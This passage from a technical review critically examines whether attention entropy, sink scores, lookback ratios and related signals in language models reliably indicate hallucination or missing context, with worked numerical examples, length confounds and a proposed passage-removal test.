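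Some of the signal was present before the model generated anything. On TriviaQA with Llama, attention over the prompt alone gave 0.77, and attention over the answer alone gave 0.87. Van Dijk suggests that part of the uncertainty is aleatoric and comes from ambiguous or incomplete prompts. But attention over the prompt may just reflect a question's subject or wording, and some subjects are harder for the model than others.

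Van Dijk also compared the distributions directly, because the probe's success doesn't show whether divergence is higher or lower in wrong answers. For each answer he took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence. Wrong answers had higher values at all three, with the largest gap at the 99th, so attention at the extremes was more concentrated in wrong answers. This goes against the dispersion claim but fits van Dijk's rival idea that hallucinations come from concentration on misleading tokens.

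Van Dijk plotted a heatmap of each head's mean divergence in right answers minus its mean in wrong ones. Positive values fit the claim that attention spreads out when the model answers wrongly. The largest differences occur across many heads in the middle layers, but Van Dijk does not say in the text whether most of them are positive or negative.

A wrong answer can have a lower average divergence than a right one but a higher maximum. Suppose a head's divergence over four tokens is 2, 2, 2, 2 in a right answer and 1, 1, 1, 4 in a wrong one. Attention in the wrong answer is more diffuse on average (1.75 against 2), but at one token it is more concentrated than anywhere in the right answer. The dispersion claim and van Dijk's rival idea could therefore both be true. When he gave the probe each head's maximum instead of its mean, AUROC fell from 0.858 to 0.795, so the averages seem to carry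 more information than the extremes. He attributes the drop to "consistent attention diffusion", but that would require the mean differences to be mostly positive.

Answer length could also produce the extremes. When a wrong TriviaQA answer was paired with a right one, the wrong one was longer 64% of the time. With a 40-token prompt, a head that puts all its weight on one token has a divergence of 3.76 after three answer tokens and 4.25 after thirty, even though it is equally focused in both cases. Van Dijk checked how well length alone predicts correctness but did not compare right and wrong answers of the same length.

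Van Dijk also reports that the extremes fall mostly on factual words such as names, but the evidence is thin. Named entities made up 67% of the 1,445 generated words analyzed and 73% of the top 1%, which is only about 15 words.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, make a stronger case for concentration. They describe hallucination as a shift from attention distributed over the input to attention concentrated on sinks, with the model relying more on its prior expectations. Their detector, SinkProbe, gives each token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens a sink score, which is roughly the average attention it receives from its own and later positions:

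$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}$$

A logistic regression then uses the few highest scores from each head. On seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, its AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.90. It beat six other attention-based detectors in 23 of the 28 model-dataset combinations, usually by 1% or 2%.

These results don't establish Binkowski and colleagues' claim that sinks are stronger in wrong answers. To show which layers matter, they sum the absolute values of the regression coefficients, which removes the signs. The probe would work just as well if sinks were weaker in wrong answers, as Head Entropy would predict.

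The high-scoring tokens are also probably not all sinks. If a head always gives half its weight to the current token and half to the one before, it has no sink, but the second-to-last token scores 1 and a token twenty places from the end scores 0.05. Binkowski and colleagues found that the top-scoring token was nearly always in the prompt, and usually the start marker, but that lower-ranked ones were often in the generated answer. Including these lower ranks improved the detector considerably. The probe also favoured tokens with long value vectors, whereas start markers usually have short ones. Some of the signal may therefore come from attention to recent words.

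### Spikes and averages in mathematical reasoning

More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used Shannon entropy and got different signs from the same quantity, depending on how they summarised it. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a selection of 500 competition problems. A logistic regression on attention features predicted wrong answers slightly better than one on output probabilities:

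| Dataset and model | AUC from output features | AUC from attention features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500, 3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

The largest gain comes from only 254 examples. If half of those answers were wrong, an AUC near 0.66 would have a standard error of about 0.03. More and Pawar's confidence interval for the gain, 0.057 to 0.095, looks too narrow for such a small sample. It probably reflects how much the gain varies between repeated splits of the same examples, not how much it would vary with new ones. Their parser also failed on some MATH-500 solutions, which could bias the sample if those solutions were wrong more often than the rest.

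More and Pawar describe their measure as unsupervised and say it needs no additional probe training, but they obtained all of these AUCs with a trained classifier. Their main measure, "temporal attention dispersion", is also misleadingly named. It is the standard deviation of entropy across layers at a single step, so it measures neither change over time nor the spread of attention. For example, three layers with entropies of 1, 2 and 3 have a standard deviation of 0.82, which stays the same if attention becomes flatter in every layer and the entropies rise to 2, 3 and 4.

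The mean and maximum entropy over a solution are the features that bear on the dispersion claim. In the 3B model on MATH-500, both had substantial weight in the classifier, but with opposite signs. A high maximum predicted a wrong answer, as More and Pawar expected, while a high mean predicted a right one. If attention were diffuse throughout a solution, both features would rise and their effects would partly cancel, so the classifier seems to respond to entropy spikes that stand out from the rest of the solution. This interpretation is uncertain because the two features probably rise and fall together, which can make their coefficients unstable.

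More and Pawar link wrong answers to moments of unusually flat attention, and van Dijk links them to moments of unusually concentrated attention. Both may occur, perhaps in different heads. But length could produce both findings. Both measures can reach higher values in longer texts, and a longer answer has more tokens at which an extreme can occur. More and Pawar did not adjust entropy for length, and solutions to harder problems are likely to be longer.

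### Attention to the current and previous tokens

Another group of detectors uses how much attention goes to the nearest tokens. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, started from the fact that a token cannot attend to later ones. The attention matrix is therefore triangular, and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are the weights that tokens give themselves. Their attention score for one head is the average logarithm of these weights:

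$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log a_{ii}$$

The method combines the heads in a layer and compares the result with a threshold. It needs no probe, and it works on finished text, including text from another model, because the researcher can run it through the network.

Researchers disagree about whether higher or lower scores indicate an error. In Sriramanan and colleagues' diagram of the method, a score at or above the threshold means hallucination. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) also associates hallucinations with higher scores. But Binkowski and colleagues cite Sriramanan and colleagues' work as finding lower scores for hallucinations, and *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats weak self-attention as a possible warning sign.

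Differences in text length could reverse the sign from one dataset to another. A head that always spreads its attention evenly gives token $i$ a self-weight of $1/i$, so its score is −1.51 on a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 on a text of 100, even after dividing by $T$. Hallucinated answers could therefore score lower than accurate ones in a dataset where they are longer and higher in one where they are shorter, even if the score is unrelated to uncertainty.

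The score is also a weak detector. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), the score's AUROC was mostly between about 0.5 and 0.67, and Binkowski and colleagues later got 0.64 to 0.77. A comparison that van Dijk cites gives 0.48 on HotpotQA with Mistral-7B.

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, looked at the attention weight on the token just before the one the model is generating. They asked Llama-3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII. In one head in layer 29, this weight was fairly high for most of the answer but dropped sharply at "falcon", which was wrong (he is holding gloves and a dagger). Most other heads gave the previous token little weight throughout. On TruthfulQA, the ten worst answers showed a similar drop relative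 to the ten best. Averaging over all heads largely hid the effect, and there was almost no difference for tokens more than two places back.

A drop of this kind can make attention either flatter or more concentrated. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the previous token and 0.4 to the start marker, for an entropy of 0.67. When the model makes an error, the weight on the previous token falls to 0.2. If the lost 0.4 goes to the start marker, entropy falls to 0.50. If it spreads evenly over eight other tokens, entropy rises to 1.89. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on general expectations and less on the immediate context when it hallucinates, but either shift in attention would be consistent with that.

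Their detector, RAUQ, selects the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the previous token. It then computes a confidence value $c_i$ for each token, starting from the first token's probability:

$$c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the generated token, $a_{i,i-1}$ is the selected head's weight on the previous token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Low confidence in one token carries over to the next, so the method can still flag an answer in which the model makes an uncertain claim and then continues fluently from it. RAUQ needs no labelled answers; it averages $-\log c_i$ over the answer and takes the highest average among the middle layers.

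RAUQ did best on average on question answering and translation for the four main models, but attention contributes only part of this. For models trained to follow instructions, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which gives the term containing attention a weight of only 0.1, and replaced $p_i$ with an entropy-based measure of confidence. When they replaced attention weights with a gradient-based measure of importance, performance fell by only 0.4%, which suggests the method doesn't depend much on attention weights as such.

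Another of their experiments used only attention, in a modified version of the LLM-Check score. They treated the diagonal weights as attention to the previous token, presumably because a model generates each token from the position of the one before. They measured success by the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the average quality of the answers improves after discarding the most uncertain ones. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for ideal rejection.

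On Llama-3.1 8B, the original score averaged 0.07 over twelve datasets. Restricting it to generated tokens raised the average to 0.10, and using only the selected heads raised it to 0.14. Full RAUQ reached 0.41. Even with selected heads, the attention-only score was negative on three datasets, including TruthfulQA (−0.03), where the drop first appeared. It was −0.11 on a set of medical questions. On those datasets, low attention to the previous token was, if anything, associated with better answers.

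RAUQ also misses errors that are common misbeliefs, such as "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. These made up most of the wrong answers that it scored as confident on TruthfulQA.

### The sign differs between heads

A comparison by Binkowski and colleagues helps explain why the direction is so inconsistent. They tested the LLM-Check weights both as a single combined score and as separate features for each head in a trained probe. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1 8B, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.68 and the probe 0.83. The probe also did better on every other combination of model and dataset.

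Head Entropy reports an even larger gap on the same model. Entropy averaged over heads scored 0.54 across five datasets, which is close to chance. A probe trained on the heads' entropies reached 0.88 on TriviaQA, 0.86 on HotpotQA and 0.74 on medical questions. The entropies of Llama's heads evidently contain information about errors, but averaging removes most of it. Either some heads become flatter in wrong answers while others become more concentrated, or only a few heads are informative and averaging them with many that hardly change hides the difference.

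Trained probes can lose their advantage on new data. Ostmeier and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC of 0.87 on the dataset they were trained on. On unseen datasets it fell to about 0.74, no better than the untrained average over heads, so what the probes had learned about particular heads did not carry over to other kinds of question.

Van Dijk's lists of selected heads fit this pattern. Within each model, no head was selected on all four datasets. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights slightly raised AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.858 to 0.872, so many heads must carry overlapping information. When features overlap, lasso often keeps one and drops the others, which makes the choice partly arbitrary.

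Van Dijk also found that no selected head was shared by all three models, but this has limited significance because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. The sixth head in layer 10 of Llama has no particular relation to the sixth head in layer 10 of Qwen. A fair comparison would match heads by what they do.

RAUQ's heads were more consistent and largely the same across tasks. However, RAUQ selects heads for high attention to the previous token, whether the answers are right or wrong. The overlap across tasks therefore shows that some heads regularly attend to the previous token, but not whether they respond to errors.

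### Does "diffuse means uncertain" survive?

The table shows the direction each study supports, and how strong the evidence for that direction is.

| Study | Attention in wrong answers | Evidence for the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Flatter on average, but almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed in advance, no probe |
| van Dijk | More extreme concentration, direction of the average unclear | Direct comparison of distributions |
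| More and Pawar | Higher entropy spikes, lower mean entropy | Coefficients of a trained classifier |
| Sriramanan and colleagues | More self-attention, though later papers disagree | Threshold on a combined score |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Less weight on the previous token in some heads | Direct comparison, but reversed on some datasets |
| Binkowski and colleagues | More concentrated on sinks | Interpretation only, signs not reported |

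The rule that diffuse attention means uncertainty does not hold in general. It fails for Llama-3.1-8B in the one study that tested it with the direction of the relationship fixed, and van Dijk found extreme concentration more often in wrong answers. In models that reason before they answer, attention may still be flatter on average when the answer is wrong. This claim rests mainly on Ostmeier and colleagues' results and needs a test with texts of equal length.

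There is much better evidence that attention patterns differ between right and wrong answers in ways that vary from head to head. These differences are enough to train a useful detector of wrong answers, given labelled answers from the same model and the same kind of question. But they give no reason to treat diffuse attention in a head as a sign of uncertainty, and the detector may lose much of its accuracy on a different kind of question.

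None of these studies separates the causes of error either. A wrong TriviaQA answer may come from missing knowledge or from a falsehood the model learned. GSM8K problems include the numbers needed to solve them, so many errors there are probably mistakes in reasoning. Even if attention reliably differed between right and wrong answers, that difference would not show which kind of error the model had made.

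## Does attention show that the needed context is missing?

A model gets information from a passage through attention, so attention could change when the model answers without drawing on a passage, even if it does not flatten in every kind of wrong answer. This can happen because the prompt does not contain the answer (missing context) or because the model fails to use a passage that does. The evidence is better for unused passages than for missing ones.

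### First-layer entropy on HaluEval-QA

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all quantised to four bits per weight to save memory. One of the four datasets, HaluEval-QA, puts a relevant passage before each question. Aiersilan computed each head's attention entropy at the last token of the answer and averaged it over the heads in the first, middle and last layers.

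In the first layer, attention entropy was higher for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, as the dispersion claim predicts. Without a probe, entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94 for Llama, 0.90 for Mistral and 0.87 for Qwen. On the three datasets without a passage, the AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.77, even in the best of the three layers. Aiersilan attributes the difference to attention concentrating on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer.

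However, no context was missing in this experiment. The right and hallucinated answers to a question both come after the same passage. The benchmark supplies both answers and the model only reads them, so entropy at the end of an answer can't reflect the model's uncertainty in choosing that answer. At most, it indicates that the answer fits the passage badly.

Even that is doubtful, because the effect is in the first layer. Queries and keys there are computed from the tokens' starting vectors, before any information has moved between tokens. A first-layer head therefore responds only to which tokens are present and where they are, so its attention cannot depend on the question's meaning. But if these models have first-layer heads that look for earlier copies of the current token, as GPT-2 Small does, those heads would have something to focus on when an answer ends with a name from the passage,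 and not when the name is absent from it. Such a signal could be useful, but an ordinary word search would provide much the same information.

The style of the answers might also explain the result. If hallucinated answers tended to be full sentences and correct answers were just names, many hallucinated answers would end in a full stop, which produces a different attention query than a name does. Length probably matters less, because with a 100-token prompt, lengthening the answer from 3 tokens to 15 raises the maximum entropy by only 0.11 nats. Aiersilan reports no control for length or wording.

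The weak results on the other datasets don't show that the entropy signal depends on the passage, because those datasets differ in other ways too. In one of them, the right and wrong answers differ by a single word, such as "Paris" and "Berlin", so there is little difference in style for entropy to reflect. A better control would be to run the HaluEval-QA answers again without the passage. If first-layer entropy still separated the right answers from the wrong ones, the passage could not be the reason.

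### Attention to the passage and to the generated text

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied answers that the model wrote itself. Their question was whether a model that strays from a passage has been attending to its own recent output instead. For a prompt of $N$ tokens followed by $t-1$ generated ones, they compute a lookback ratio for each head:

$$\text{LR}_t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{context}}}{\bar a_{\text{context}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \bar a_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{tj}, \qquad \bar a_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_{tj}$$

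The ratio compares the average weight per token in the context with that in the generated text, so a head that weights all tokens evenly scores 0.5 at any length. A head that splits its weight equally between a 200-token article and 20 generated tokens scores 0.09, because each generated token gets ten times as much weight on average.

Attention sinks can distort this ratio too. Suppose the start marker counts as one of the 200 prompt tokens and gets 0.9 of the weight, with the rest spread evenly. The ratio is then 0.92, although the head hardly attends to the article. The ratio is undefined at the first generated token because there is no earlier output. *LEMON* (2026), which uses the same features to monitor new models, sets the second average to zero there. Every head then scores 1, so the ratio contains no information about a one-token answer.

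Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated parts and agreed with human judgments on 97% of 70 sampled summaries. About half the summaries and two thirds of the answers had no hallucinations. A logistic regression then used the average ratio of each of the 1,024 heads to predict whether a stretch of text was accurate. The table compares its AUROC with that of a similar classifier that used the hidden states of layer 28. Each range covers the results of training on questions and on summaries.

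| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches, same task | 0.89–0.91 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Marked stretches, other task | 0.82–0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.85–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.66 | 0.58–0.59 |

Testing on windows is closer to real use, where nobody has marked the suspicious parts in advance. Both classifiers performed poorly on windows from a new task, though the performance of the one using lookback ratios dropped less.

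Chuang and colleagues also applied the 7B classifier to Llama-2-13B-Chat after fitting a linear map from the larger model's 1,600 heads to the smaller one's 1,024. On marked stretches, the transferred classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for classifiers trained directly on the 13B model. Using the classifier to choose the best of eight candidates for each eight-token chunk raised the 7B model's share of accurate summaries on another news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%.

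This is good evidence that attention contains information about whether a model is using its sources, since the documents included the correct facts. It is weaker evidence that models attend less to the context when they hallucinate, because the regression fits a separate weight for each head, which can be positive or negative. The experiment also did not include prompts with the needed facts removed.

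The lookback ratio measures where attention goes, whereas entropy measures how widely it spreads. Suppose the passage is "The bridge opened in 1932" and the model has generated "It opened in the year". If each word is one token and nothing else is in the prompt, a head could behave in any of these ways:

| Where the head's weight goes | Attention entropy | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All on "1932" | 0 | 1 |
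| All on "year" | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly over the passage | 1.61 | 1 |
| Evenly over the generated text | 1.61 | 0 |
| Evenly over both | 2.30 | 0.5 |

A head that puts all its weight on the date has an entropy of 0 and a lookback ratio of 1. Its entropy would be the same if it put all its weight on the model's own last word, and its ratio would be the same if it spread its weight over the whole passage. Both measures can also fail to show that a passage is irrelevant. If the passage is "The library opened in 1958", a head that attends to years may put all its weight on "1958", which again gives an entropy of 0 and a ratio of 1.

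### Attention to the words that determine the answer

The same approach works for questions without a passage if the researcher knows which words in the question matter. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) calls these words constraints because the answer has to satisfy them. In "Tell me the year the basketball player Kobe Bryant was born in", the constraint is the player's name. A request for a film by a certain director that won a certain award has two constraints, the director and the award.

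They measure the attention to a constraint at the last position $T$ of the prompt. One version uses the attention weight alone. The other multiplies it by the length of the vector that the head would copy, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, and takes the largest value among the constraint's tokens $C$:

$$m_C^{(\ell,h)} = \max_{c \in C}\; a_{Tc}^{(\ell,h)}\,\big\|f^{(\ell,h)}(x_c)\big\|$$

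Here $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. Their simple detector, SAT Probe, uses attention to each constraint to predict whether the answer satisfies it. They tested it on more than 40,000 prompts from ten datasets with Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It performed about as well as the model's own confidence, and it could predict errors from the first half of the layers alone.

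The direction of the effect is clearer here than for Lookback Lens, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared the measurements without a probe. When they grouped the birth-year questions by total contribution from the player's name, accuracy was higher in the groups with larger contributions. They note that the opposite result had been equally plausible beforehand. The vectors in this part of the attention update were shorter when the model was wrong, so the magnitude claim has the wrong sign here.

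The prompt always contains the name, but the model may or may not know the fact. Earlier work suggests why attention might reflect this difference. In "LeBron James professionally plays", MLPs seem to add "basketball" to the vectors at the player's name, and attention heads then carry it to the last position. If the model never learned the fact, there is less information at the name for those heads to carry. Missing knowledge can therefore change attention even though the fact is not in the prompt.

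The signal may still reflect how familiar the name is rather than whether the model can supply the requested fact. Yuksekgonul and colleagues predicted a player's popularity from attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in every model. They measured popularity by the number of site links on the player's Wikidata page. The models were also more accurate on popular players. A fairer test would compare two facts about the same player, one that the model can supply correctly and one that it can't.

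### Errors against the input and errors of knowledge

If attention mainly reflects the use of context, attention-based detectors should do best on errors that involve the input. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested this by separating two types of hallucination. They call an output intrinsic if it contradicts or goes beyond the supplied text, and extrinsic if the model's training data does not support it. If a passage says that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but still counts as an intrinsic hallucination. Other papers, including Aiersilan's, use "extrinsic" for claims that the input does not support.

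For extrinsic errors, Hajji and colleagues used questions about Wikipedia facts and about things that don't exist. For intrinsic errors, they used passages that contradict real-world facts, passages that contradict themselves, and questions from SQuAD 2.0 whose answers are not in the passage. Only the SQuAD 2.0 questions clearly lack the needed context.

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, did best on extrinsic errors across six models. RAUQ, the detector by Vazhentsev and colleagues, combines each token's probability with attention to the previous token. Two new versions of RAUQ, which average attention over the input or over all earlier tokens, did best on intrinsic errors. For Qwen2.5-7B on the self-contradictory passages, the AUROC was 0.47 for semantic entropy, 0.50 for perplexity, 0.71 for the original RAUQ and 0.72 for both new versions.

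Hajji and colleagues conclude that attention to the input reveals intrinsic hallucinations, but their formula makes this hard to accept. One version averages the weights on every earlier token. Attention weights sum to one, so for a prompt of $m$ tokens the average at the $t$-th generated token is

$$\bar a_t = \frac{1-s_t}{m+t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the token's weight on itself. Apart from $s_t$, this depends only on the number of tokens. It is the same whether the head attends to the passage, the start marker or the model's own output. The version that averages over the input does depend on where attention goes, but it can never exceed $1/m$. With a 200-token prompt, both are at most 0.005.

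In RAUQ's formula, these averages replace the weight on the previous token, so $c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\bar a_t c_{t-1}$, with $c_1 = p_1$. When $\bar a_t$ is this small, the second term almost vanishes for any reasonably probable token, and the uncertainty of a $T$-token answer becomes roughly

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t \;+\; \frac{T-1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity, and the second depends only on answer length. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second part adds nothing for one token, 0.35 for two and 0.62 for ten. RAUQ's advantage over perplexity may therefore arise largely because longer answers are wrong more often, or because the small attention term limits the penalty for very improbable tokens. Hajji and colleagues attribute the near-identical results of the two versions to low attention values. They also chose $\alpha$ to maximise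 AUROC on the benchmarks they report, which would favour RAUQ over baselines with nothing to tune.

The results on unanswerable questions give little support either. Another version of RAUQ, run on Mistral-7B, scored them between answerable questions and questions about nonexistent things. But Hajji and colleagues say that the signal became less distinct within the SQuAD data, where the passages and questions are most alike. The score also includes output probabilities, so the remaining difference may not come from attention.

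### Predictions that depend on a few heads

Instead of observing attention, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, disrupt it. They switch off a random 15% of the heads in one layer, record the model's prediction for each token, and repeat this with 40 random selections. If $p^{(s)}$ is the prediction under selection $s$ and $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the fragility of a token is

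$$\text{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{40}\sum_{s=1}^{40} H\big(p^{(s)}\big)$$

Mutual information (MI) can distinguish between cases that have the same output entropy. Suppose a token has two possible values. If the model gives each value 50% under every selection, output entropy is high but MI is zero. If the model gives 90% to one value under half the selections and 90% to the other value under the rest, output entropy is just as high, but MI is 0.37 nats. The main score gives less weight to disagreement between similar words, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

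The method removes the output of whole heads rather than flattening their attention weights, so it tests whether a prediction depends on particular heads, not whether attention is flat. Kim and colleagues predicted that the method would help when the model takes the answer from a passage, because specific heads have to copy it, but not when the model recalls the answer.

Their results with four models mostly agree. On three datasets with passages, their best variant tied with or beat the strongest baseline in eight of twelve cases, though only three of the wins were statistically significant. It was significantly worse in the other four. On TriviaQA without documents, it did no better than the answer's probability and often did worse.

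The benefit was clearest among answers the model was confident in. With Qwen3-4B, Kim and colleagues took the more confident half of the answers and discarded either the most fragile half of these or the half with the highest output entropy:

| Dataset | Errors before discarding | After discarding by fragility | After discarding by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA (short stories) | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
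| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Recalled answers are at least as fragile as answers drawn from a passage. When Kim and colleagues switched off the four most important heads for each of the 200 most fragile tokens, the prediction changed for 57% of the tokens on TriviaQA and for 19% to 41% on the datasets with passages. Recall also depends on particular heads, but measuring this dependence adds little to what can be learned from the output about whether the answer is right. The method can also fail when the model is given a passage. On BabiQA, switching off heads barely changed Llama-2-7B's predictions, so right and wrong answers had the same score.

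### Does the passage help?

A detector of missing context should also recognise a passage that is present but useless. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, asked TriviaQA questions with four kinds of context: none, a passage with the right answer, the same passage with the answer changed, and a passage taken from an unrelated question. The accuracies of three of their six models show how much the context matters:

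| Model | No passage | Correct | Altered | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71% | 89% | 36% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 91% | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44% | 82% | 30% | 29% |

An irrelevant passage is worse than no passage for all three models, and for Qwen2.5 3B it is as harmful as a false one. Removing a passage is therefore a different experiment from replacing it.

Liu and colleagues compare two passages for the same question by computing an internal score for each. They find the passage tokens that receive the most attention, average their vectors, and take the cosine similarity with the final hidden state of each output token. They then subtract a measure of how much the MLPs draw on stored knowledge. In the four models tested, the correct passage scored higher than an irrelevant one in 71% to 91% of cases and higher than an altered one in 70% to 86%, compared with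 50% for guessing.

Asking the models to rate their confidence worked much less well on altered passages, where the rating was higher with the correct passage in only about 20% of cases. Equal ratings count as failures, which probably explains why this figure is so far below 50%. On irrelevant passages, ratings given before the model answered did nearly as well as the internal score, averaging 79% against 84%.

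The internal score shows that the model's state differs between useful and useless passages, but it does not measure attention dispersion. Attention only selects the tokens, and the score depends on the direction of their vectors. An irrelevant passage is also about a different subject, so the comparison may partly detect a mismatch in topic. These percentages measure how often the better of two passages gets the higher score, but a practical detector would have to judge a single passage.

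### The passage-removal test

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of missing context is to ask the model the same question with a passage that contains the answer, with an irrelevant passage of equal length, and with no passage. The main test compares the first two prompts, because they are equally long. The prompt with no passage shows how the model behaves when it can use only what it learned in training.

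The researcher should measure attention at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, so that differences between the answers don't affect the result. Van Dijk found that attention over the prompt alone predicts errors, which suggests that there may already be a useful signal at that point.

The same outcome can support one claim about attention and contradict another. For example, with the right passage, a head attending over 200 tokens might give 0.5 of its weight to the start marker, 0.4 to "1932" and 0.1 evenly to the rest, for an entropy of 1.47. With an irrelevant passage, the 0.4 has to go elsewhere. If it goes to the start marker, entropy falls to 0.85 and the share of attention on all other tokens drops from 0.5 to 0.1. If it spreads evenly over the other tokens, entropy rises to 3.34 and their total share stays at 0.5. The date is missing in both cases, but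 raw entropy moves in opposite directions and the attention share changes in only one.

The test also needs to account for questions the model can answer without the passage. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 71% of Liu and colleagues' questions this way. If removing the passage changes attention equally on questions the model can and cannot answer without it, the change reflects the missing passage. If attention changes only on questions the model cannot answer without the passage, the change is closer to a sign of uncertainty. Questions about invented facts would avoid this problem, because no model could have learned the answers.

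Kim and colleagues ran part of this test. They asked the same 5,000 SQuAD questions with and without the passage, and average answer quality fell from 0.87 to 0.11 on an automatic scale from 0 to 1. As a predictor of errors, their fragility score trailed answer probability by 0.034 with the passage (not statistically significant) and by 0.054 without it (significant). They take this as confirmation that the method works only when answers come from context. But the two gaps are similar and their confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that removing the passage widened the gap. It also doesn't test whether the score rises when the passage is removed, only how well the score ranks answers within each condition.

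Liu and colleagues included all three conditions, plus an altered passage. They took their irrelevant passages from other questions, which does not guarantee equal lengths, and they used attention only to select tokens. Repeating the design with length-matched passages and recording each head's entropy and sink weight at the end of the prompt would test the dispersion claim directly.

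## How is the size of an activation measured, and what does it depend on?

According to the magnitude claim, attention blocks and MLPs write longer vectors into the residual stream when the model is uncertain. To test this, a researcher must first decide whether to measure the size of these updates by their absolute length, their length relative to the hidden state, or their effect on the prediction. An update can be large by one measure and negligible by another. Its size also depends on the layer, the token's position and the kind of word, factors that may have nothing to do with uncertainty.

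### Five measures of size

Let $h$ be the hidden state just before a component writes to it and $u$ the component update, so that the new state is $h+u$. The length of a vector is its Euclidean norm, $\|u\| = \sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}$. A report of "a large shift" may refer to any of these quantities:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Length of the hidden state | $\|h\|$ |
| Length of the update | $\|u\|$ |
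| Relative size of the update | $\|u\| / \|h\|$ |
| Angle $\theta$ through which the update turns the state | $\cos\theta = \dfrac{h\cdot(h+u)}{\|h\|\,\|h+u\|}$ |
| Change in the decoded prediction | $D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(h+u)\,\|\,p(h)\big)$ |

The last row uses the logit lens, which computes a prediction $p(h)$ by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an earlier hidden state, as if no layers followed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much that prediction changes. Training fits the unembedding matrix to final hidden states only, so predictions decoded from early layers may not mean much.

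Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used close relatives of most of these measures on Llama 3.1 70B. Instead of the turning angle, they reported the cosine of the angle $\phi$ between the update and the existing state. They interpret a cosine near zero as writing a new feature, a negative one as erasing a feature and a positive one as strengthening it. With $r = \|u\|/\|h\|$, the two angles are related by

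$$\tan\theta = \frac{r\sin\phi}{1 + r\cos\phi}$$

A perpendicular update one tenth as long as the state turns it by only about 6 degrees.

The cosine also depends on whether the update is compared with the state before the update or the state after it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) describes using the state after. An update perpendicular to the old state then has a positive cosine, because the new state contains the update.

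### Two updates of the same length

Suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers per token and is currently (3, 4), which has length 5. One component could add (3, 4), and another could add (−4, 3). Suppose also that the vocabulary has two tokens, whose logits are the two coordinates of the resulting state after normalisation.

| | Add (3, 4) | Add (−4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 5 | 5 |
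| Relative size | 1 | 1 |
| New state | (6, 8) | (−1, 7) |
| Length of the new state | 10 | 7.1 |
| Turning angle | 0° | 45° |
| Change in the decoded prediction | 0 | 0.16 nats |

Most current models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector of $d$ coordinates to length $\sqrt d$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

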